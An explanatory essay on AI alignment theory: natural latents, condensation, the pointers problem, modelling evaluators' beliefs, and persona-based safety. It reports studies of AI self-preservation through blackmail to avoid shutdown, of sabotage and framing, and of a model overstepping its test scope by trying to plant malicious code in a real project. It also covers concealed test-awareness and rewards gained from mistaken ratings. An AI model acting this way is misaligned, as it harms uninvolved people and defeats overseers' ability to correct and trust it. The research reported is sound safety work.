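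Finally, the theorems do not identify the counterpart of Alice's latent in Bob's model. They show that her latent is a function of his, but his could be the entire internal state of a neural network, and the function could be extremely complicated. Chan, Lang and Jenner illustrate this with a code that is easy to apply and practically impossible to reverse. The coded message contains all the information in the original, as information theory measures it, but a reader without the key can't recover it. Wentworth agreed that this was a real gap and said he was working on it. In their 2025 paper, he and Lorell still leave the agents with the hard work of finding out which words refer to which latents.

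Some of the 2023 criticism no longer applies, because the newer theorems need only two observables and give a definite error for each case. Soares had tried to explain the concept of a window with an earlier theorem, but found that it held only for an infinite number of variables, while the world has a finite number of windows. Chan, Lang and Jenner similarly objected that a theorem about infinite distance would miss the rotation of a gear, which matters to someone a few feet away but is lost in noise in another galaxy.

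Soares also complained that Wentworth tended to read more into his technical results than they contained. Wentworth and Lorell overreached in at least one other case. They had once worked with a looser definition, which let a natural latent keep some randomness of its own but gave weaker guarantees. They then announced a proof that a strict natural latent exists wherever a loose one does. An update to the forum version of *Natural Latents* reports that the proof had a fatal flaw and that the question is still open. The two main theorems do not depend on the answer, but it affects how often the strict definition will apply.

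### From gases to friendship

Even a complete theory of temperature might explain little about values. *A Test Suite for Concepts*, an essay published in June 2026, criticizes Wentworth and Lorell for repeatedly discussing gases, dogs and trees, and very rarely friendship, loyalty, beauty or goodness. Yet the latter concepts matter most in arguments about alignment. The essay proposes a fixed list of test cases, which starts with balls, oranges and an enclosed gas and ends with monogamy and consciousness.

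Readers suggested harder examples. Chairs vary so much in shape that they may be united by their use, which is to seat one person, and a mind without a body to seat might have no reason to group them together. Whether something counts as dishonest may depend on who is involved. People set traps that trick ants into carrying poison home as food, and hardly anyone would call this dishonest, because people do not think of themselves as communicating with ants. The reader who gave this example worried that a superintelligent AI might see its dealings with people the same way.

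A reader of *The Plan* (2025), Wentworth's latest yearly account of his research, generalises the objection. Concepts such as love and humour may come naturally to humans because of how human minds work, and an AI with a different kind of mind may not share them.

This objection has a partial answer. An AI that must predict people has reason to form a concept of love whether or not it can love, just as it does for hunger. Love also leaves traces in many parts of a person's life, which is roughly what redundancy requires. But the reader adds that human values change as people grow wiser and reflect, in a direction that also depends on human minds. A concept that fits how people love today might not determine what they would count as love in circumstances nobody has yet faced. The theorems don't cover such cases, because they apply only to observables that both agents already predict.

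Wentworth regards natural latents as an unfinished theory of concepts. He expects "tree" and "car" to require several latents combined, each natural only when others are held fixed. In *The Plan* he calls natural latents a first foothold and lists what is missing. The theory identifies which information two minds will share, but not how they will represent it. It may pick out the variables that belong in a law, such as the pressure and temperature of a gas, but not the law that connects them. It also does not explain why engineers in many fields draw their systems as boxes joined by lines.

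All of this belongs to what Wentworth calls the "territory-first" approach, which starts from physical systems. The "mind-first" approach, which he considers much less developed, would start from trained neural networks and work out how they store the structure of the world, ideally without knowing that structure in advance. One reader of *The Plan* thought even his progress so far amounted to a slightly better understanding of toy cases. On this view, asking for the formula for good concepts is like asking for the formula for a strong economy.

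### Condensation

A rival theory addresses the problem of combining latents. Demski introduced it to a wider audience in *Condensation* (2025), a review of work by Sam Eisenstat. Demski notes that its aims and methods resemble those of natural latents, since both are meant to explain how a mind should choose its latent variables.

Ordinary data compression puts everything into one block, and recovering any part may require unpacking the whole block. Condensation sorts the information into separate packets, so that answering a typical question requires only a few. Each packet belongs to a particular group of observables. To score a model on any group of observables, one adds up the bits in all the packets that contribute to that group and compares the total with the fewest bits that could describe it. A perfect condensation reaches this minimum for every group.

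Suppose the observables are 36 points on a page, arranged in four clusters that form two pairs. A good condensation has one packet for the shape that all the clusters share, one for the location of each pair, one for the centre of each cluster, and one for the remaining scatter of each point. Answering a question about one cluster requires only the packets that concern it. A model with one large packet for the whole page would describe all 36 points together just as well, but it would score very poorly on small groups.

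Eisenstat proves that two agents with perfect condensations of the same observables will agree in a particular sense. One agent's packets for a group and for all larger groups that contain it determine the other agent's packet for that group. If there is only one shared packet, this reduces to the result that two natural latents determine each other.

Condensation therefore gives a more realistic picture of a mind with many connected concepts, but its guarantee is weaker, since one agent may store under "oak" some of the information that the other stores under "tree". It has the same limits as natural latents. Someone has to choose the observables, and a perfect condensation exists only if each packet can be determined from any single observable to which it contributes.

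### Whether neural networks converge

Wentworth and Lorell think convergence is largely an observed fact that needs explaining. Babies learn words from a handful of examples, which would be impossible unless they had already narrowed down what a word might mean. Researchers can find features inside neural networks that people recognise. They can also merge separate networks into one that works, though this is weaker evidence because merged language models usually start from the same base model. A 2024 study by Huh and colleagues suggests that modern networks are converging on similar internal representations.

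Chan, Lang and Jenner found the evidence more mixed. Image networks often develop similar internal circuits, but separate training runs of the language model BERT generalised in different ways. In a 2023 study of small algebra problems, networks with the same design, trained on the same data in the same order, still learned different representations. Soares suspects that any definition of natural abstractions loose enough to include windows will include a great many others, and that a mind's design, training and goals will determine which ones it uses.

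In *Concept frustration*, Parisini, Soelistyo and colleagues (2026) describe a more recent experiment on what happens when people and a network share some concepts but not others. They illustrate the problem with a traveller who believes the Earth is flat and navigates by the distance to each pole. The traveller expects one distance to grow as the other shrinks. But someone who dives into the ocean gets closer to both poles at once, which makes no sense without the concept of depth.

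They tested this with models that must first estimate a set of human-chosen concepts and then use only those estimates to reach an answer. Across 600 artificial datasets, they varied how a hidden concept was related to the known ones. When the hidden concept conflicted with the known ones, the restricted models gave less accurate answers, estimated the known concepts less well, and distorted the relationships between them. An unrestricted network did about as well in these cases as when the hidden concept reinforced the known ones, so the restricted models' errors were not simply due to a harder task.

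The team then used real data. One task was to detect sarcasm in 28,000 news headlines, with positive and negative sentiment as the known concepts and sentiment intensity as the missing one. Another was to tell gulls from terns in photographs. In both tasks, adding the missing concept reduced the conflict between the two known concepts and the features the network had learned. The evidence is weak, with p = 0.0488 in each case from ten overlapping splits of the data. The effect also appeared only under a measure that weighted features by their relevance to the task.

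The experiment suggests that a concept can be partly shared. An AI could learn "positive" and "negative" from human labels and still relate them differently than people do, because it lacks a third concept that affects both, or has one that people lack. The experiment does not test whether separately trained networks arrive at the same concepts.

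## Happiness in a language model: knowing a concept and aiming at it

A language model learns the word "happiness" from a vast amount of human writing, so it does not have to arrive at the concept independently. If someone describes a widower who insists he is fine but has stopped eating, the model's reply will usually treat his claim as doubtful, as a person's would. The model seems to have concepts of the things people value.

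In the comments on *The Pointers Problem*, alignment researcher Richard Ngo said he expected an advanced AI to understand very well what he meant by English words, and even what a more intelligent version of him would want those words to refer to. People could then find the AI's counterpart to a human concept by naming that concept in English. He asked why this would not solve the problem.

Wentworth answered that the AI must also *do* what he means, which depends on what its training rewards. Suppose developers train an AI to maximise how often he presses a button, and he promises to press it in return for the design of a fusion power generator. The AI may know exactly what he wants, but it will still give him a design with side effects that he is unlikely to notice until after he has pressed the button.

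Ngo agreed, but thought that making an AI care about a concept, which he called the motivation problem, was a different problem from finding the concept's counterpart in the AI. The motivation problem doesn't involve ghosts, because it arises only once someone has found the counterpart. He suggested that alignment consists of the pointers problem and the motivation problem.

Another reader doubted that we could find a concept in an AI by naming it. An AI's concept of a fusion generator might include only what makes fusion efficient and leave out the safety guidelines that a person would include. Physicists have used the word "gravity" for rather different things under successive theories, and an AI might also use familiar words with different meanings.

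Wentworth said that finding a variable means knowing which part of the AI matches the human concept, or having some other way to single it out. People can't build a training signal around the variable if they know only that it exists.

### Four aliens

Ngo then imagined an alien who comes to understand human happiness after a long conversation but does not care about it. He said that if this is a pointers problem, it is very different from the one posed by a child who believes in ghosts.

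Ngo also described four aliens who differ in what it would take to motivate them. The first obeys any command it understands, so a precise English phrase is a sufficient pointer. The second responds to rewards and needs a few labelled examples. The third would acquire human values only through brain surgery, so the surgeon must know which neurons hold the concept. The fourth would change only after millennia of selective breeding. He argued that if a pointer has to be whatever gets the AI to act, it starts to look like an entire plan for alignment.

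Wentworth replied that every case requires singling out the intended thing and nothing else. Commands must cover everything the obedient alien would not guess. Rewards must leave no loopholes. The surgeon must find the right neurons and make sure the match is robust. He therefore defined the pointers problem more narrowly, as specifying what a person means well enough that one *could* use the specification to make an AI do it, assuming someone can get AIs to follow specifications.

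This concedes much of Ngo's point, because it sets aside most of what he called motivation. But Wentworth keeps his main point, since an AI's knowledge of a concept is no help until something in its instructions, training or design picks that concept out. How hard that is depends on the AI, and for the obedient alien it may take one careful sentence.

A later commenter asked whether rewards need to be so exact, since the human brain's reward system manages to give people their values. Wentworth accepted that a reward might not have to match the goal it instils. Developers would still need to know what goal they wanted the finished system to have.

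### What language models have changed

Today's language models resemble two of Ngo's aliens. Developers train them with examples and rewards, and afterwards they mostly follow instructions in English. In 2026 a writer on LessWrong argued that this overturns much of the earlier thinking about alignment. In 2014 the philosopher Nick Bostrom pointed out that a programmer could not simply tell an AI to promote happiness, because any definition would ultimately have to be written in terms of arithmetic and memory addresses. A language model instead learns the meaning of "happiness" from how people use the word.

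Models can also infer the unstated context of a request. In one of the writer's examples, a child asks where the farm is that their dog went to, and the model works out that it should tell the child to ask their parents.

The writer also cites a 2022 result in which people preferred answers from InstructGPT, which OpenAI had trained with human feedback, to answers from GPT-3, a model more than 100 times larger. GPT-3 had presumably learned at least as much about what words mean. The result supports Ngo's distinction, because the smaller model's advantage came from training it to use its knowledge for the user's purposes.

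The writer concludes that alignment is now tractable, though not solved. Someone still has to choose good values. Users can trick models into abandoning their values, and models sometimes fail without being tricked. The test has also been easy so far, because models with little long-term memory only have to behave well for a short time before they start afresh.

### When ratings reward appearances

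Human feedback directs a model towards whatever evaluators approve of, and they may approve because they wrongly believe something happened. In a 2017 experiment, people watched videos of a simulated robot hand that was supposed to grasp a ball. They sometimes rewarded the hand when it was only in front of the ball, because it looked as if it had grasped it.

Lang and Forré (2025), in *Modeling Human Beliefs about AI Behavior for Scalable Oversight*, suggest a way to learn from such mistaken ratings. If the designers know that the evaluator *believed* the hand had grasped the ball, they can count the rating in favour of grasping. Lang's earlier work with other colleagues treated a belief as a set of probabilities over everything that might have happened, which no real evaluator could work out. The newer paper instead assumes that people think in terms of a limited number of features.

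A human belief model, in this sense, has four parts. The first is a list of features the person cares about. The second, λ, gives the actual strength of each feature in any piece of AI behaviour ξ. The third, ε, gives the strength that the person believes each feature has after seeing an observation o. The fourth is anything known in advance about what the person could value. If the person gives feature i a weight Rᵢ, the true value of the behaviour and the person's rating are

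value(ξ) = Σᵢ λᵢ(ξ) · Rᵢ

rating(o) = Σᵢ εᵢ(o) · Rᵢ.

The same weights appear in both lines, so ratings can reveal them even when the evaluator's beliefs are wrong. The ratings determine the true value of all behaviour if every real pattern of features is a weighted sum of patterns that the evaluator believed they saw. This condition is also necessary if nothing is known in advance about the weights.

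One of the paper's examples concerns an evaluator of computer code. Here is a shortened version with invented ratings.

| Code | Features the evaluator believes it has | Rating |
|---|---|---|
| A | valid | 3 |
| B | valid, simple | 4 |
| C | valid, syntax error | 1 |
| D | valid, security hole | −7 |

Code A also has a security hole, which the evaluator missed. The first three ratings imply a weight of 3 for validity, 1 for simplicity and −2 for a syntax error, but they fit a weight of +10 for security holes as well as −10. An AI that learned +10 would try to write insecure code. Adding D shows that the weight is −10, because subtracting 3 for validity from D's rating of −7 leaves −10. The designers can then work out that A is really worth 3 − 10 = −7.

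The same correction would help with the hidden atrocity, since an AI that knew what people infer from a quiet news broadcast would attribute their approval to peace. But the correction requires knowing what the evaluator believed and detecting the features that are actually present. To find the hole in A, for example, someone must be better at reading code than the evaluator.

Lang and Forré suggest that a large pre-trained model could provide this knowledge. Its features must be rich enough to express the person's values and beliefs, but they need not be the same as the person's features. The ratings must still be enough to determine the values. This is close to Ngo's idea, because the AI's grasp of human concepts helps the designers interpret human feedback. The proposal is theoretical for now, and they do not test it on a real model.

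### Knowing better and doing otherwise

Anthropic, which develops the Claude models, found that AI models sometimes behaved very badly in fictional dilemmas, for example by blackmailing an engineer to avoid being shut down. In *Teaching Claude Why*, Kutasov, Jermyn and colleagues (2026) tried to train this behavior out of Claude Sonnet 4. Their three tests gave the model an opportunity to blackmail someone, sabotage research or frame someone for a crime. On average, it took the opportunity 22% of the time.

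They first trained it on about 10,000 examples of an AI behaving well in very similar dilemmas, which only reduced the rate to 15%. When the AI in the examples also discussed its ethical reasons, the rate fell to about 3%, and with nearly three times as much of this data it fell to about 1%.

A very different dataset did equally well with 1/28 as much text. In its examples, a *user* faces an ethical dilemma and the model gives advice. Claude Sonnet 4 wrote the advice, then revised it using the relevant part of its constitution, Anthropic's statement of how Claude should behave. Without this final revision, the rate of misbehaviour was 19%.

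So with some prompting, the model could already produce the moral judgement that it had failed to apply to its own conduct. That looks more like a failure to aim at the concept than a lack of the concept. A lack of knowledge may still have played some part, because in another experiment, training on documents about the constitution and on stories about well-behaved AIs cut the rate of blackmail from 65% to 19%.

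Training on dilemmas like those in the tests improved the test results but did not reduce misbehaviour in separate automated audits. Claude Sonnet 4.5, which had some training of this kind, almost never blackmailed anyone in the test, but it still misbehaved far more often than the later Claude Opus 4.5 in situations unlike its training. Lindsey (2026), in *Interpretability team priorities update*, likewise reports that alignment training often generalises poorly, and that attempts to shape Claude's character often change its behaviour only in narrow contexts. The examples meant to teach good conduct also fitted something much narrower, which is the kind of loophole Wentworth had in mind when he discussed the alien that responds to rewards.

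Such failures still occur. *Agentic Misalignment in Summer 2026* (Lynch, Hughes and colleagues, 2026) describes four more in advanced models, including code sabotage and assistance with fraud.

One real failure occurred in July 2026, when the UK AI Security Institute (AISI), a government body, was testing the hacking abilities of Claude Mythos 5 with internet access switched on. UK AISI's *Investigating alignment failures in AISI’s incident* (2026) reports that the model tried to slip malicious code into a real software project whose maintainer had nothing to do with the test. The attempt caused no real-world harm. Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of the UK AISI cybertesting incident* (2026) counts 9 of 43 runs in which the model went beyond the test's intended scope in ways that affected real people or organisations.

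Järviniemi, Souly and colleagues (2026), in *Alignment Investigation of Mythos 5's behaviour*, recreated the situation in simulations. The model often reasoned, on invalid grounds, that the people it was attacking were simulated. It also frequently attacked in situations where, when asked directly, it stated that an attack would harm real people. Models from other companies showed similar behaviour, though less prominently.

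Two findings count against blaming the attacks on a bad inference about a latent variable, namely whether there is a real person at the other end of a connection. The model often gave the right answer when asked, and UK AISI found that telling it the target was a real, uninvolved person did not make attacks less frequent. This evidence is not conclusive, because the targets in the recreated tests really were simulated, and a model that suspected this might have disbelieved what it was told. But Järviniemi and colleagues advise evaluators to treat bad behaviour as important evidence even when a model's reasoning mentions a simulation.

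### Aiming the AI's own search

If ratings and examples can miss their target, perhaps developers could work on the AI's internals directly, as Ngo's surgeon does. Wentworth proposed this in 2022. He assumed that a capable AI would contain a general-purpose search process, which takes a description of a goal and looks for ways to achieve it. He also assumed that the AI would have internal concepts that match human ones, as the natural abstraction hypothesis predicts. Developers would find the search process and the concept they want, then make that concept the goal of the search. The AI would no longer aim at anyone's approval, so mistaken approval would matter less.

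Researchers have made some progress on finding the concepts. Fraser-Taliente, Kantamneni and colleagues (2026), in *Natural Language Autoencoders Produce Unsupervised Explanations of LLM Activations*, train two copies of a language model together, one to describe a piece of the model's internal activity in words and the other to reconstruct the activity from that description alone. The description helps only if it contains information about the activity. With this method they found cases in which Claude Opus 4.6 believed it was being tested but did not say so. Ayonrinde and Lindsey (2026), in *Circuits Updates*, describe another tool, which reads out concepts from the middle of a model's computation, including latent variables the model uses in its reasoning.

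Lindsey reports that Anthropic's interpretability team found it difficult to explain neural networks completely and has moved away from that goal, but is having more success translating their internal activity into text. Anthropic already uses such tools to monitor its models, but the team does not consider them reliable enough to be the main defence.

Wentworth's proposal requires both a way to read concepts and a search process with an identifiable place for a goal. A language model may not have such a process. Kutasov and colleagues found that Claude Sonnet 4 misbehaved much more often in one of their tests when the AI in the scenario had a name other than Claude. They think the model was partly setting aside the character it had been trained to play. If a model's aims depend that much on its character, developers might do better to choose the character than to look for a single goal inside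 the model.

### Beyond the human example

According to *I'm Bearish On Personas For ASI Safety* (Bostock, 2026), Anthropic appears to rely on roughly that approach. On this view, a model trained only to predict text can imitate many characters, or personas, and later training selects one. Bostock thinks this works fairly well at present because the training text contains many helpful and kind people, so a few examples can pick out a persona with those traits. Such a model learns human values through a pointer to a persona, and the persona is mostly a model of a certain type of human.

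Bostock expects the pointer to fail for a superintelligence. The training text contains no kind superintelligence to imitate, so the model would have to work out how its persona should treat things no human has ever thought about. People's values also change as they come to understand more. The values of a model made superintelligent mainly by rewards for solving programming and mathematics problems would develop differently from those of people who became far wiser by methods they approved of. Bostock compares the model's training to growing up on such problems "while being given heroin and electric shocks".

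Bostock does not think shared concepts can close the gap, because people's predictions would differ too much from a superintelligence's for the theorems on natural latents to apply. Bostock also doubts that goodness is a simple concept that any mind would find, because people who claim to have a simple account of it tend to leave out much of what Bostock values.

One commenter pointed out that humans have no benevolent superintelligence to imitate either. Any way of making people much more intelligent could also change their values, so a fair comparison would need to specify the method of enhancement. Selecting embryos seems fairly safe but could raise intelligence only to a limited extent, while direct changes to the brain might have the same problem as training a language model.

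Another commenter expected a model's motivations to persist as it became more capable, because it would never have to guess what a superintelligence would do. The danger on this view is a persona that only appeared to care about what is good and shows its real motives once it has power. The problem with ratings applies here too, because training that rewards the appearance of good values could produce such a persona.

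A third suggestion was to first build AIs that can do safety research at a roughly human level. The training text contains many people they could resemble, and they could then work on how to align a superintelligence. Others in the discussion hoped that well-meaning models would refuse to help build dangerous successors. Bostock replied that developers would retrain any model whose objections stopped it from working.

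When asked how humans acquire their values, Bostock admitted to having no detailed account, but thought it enough that the process differs from the training of language models. If someone fires a paintball at a wall in the dark, and a friend later shoots an arrow at the same wall, the arrow will probably miss the paint. This analogy treats the two shots as independent, but the processes they represent are not, because a language model starts from human writing and developers keep correcting it. Those corrections help only while people can still tell good behaviour from bad. Starting with human-level AI researchers would delay the point when people can't, but those researchers would then have to solve the problem themselves.
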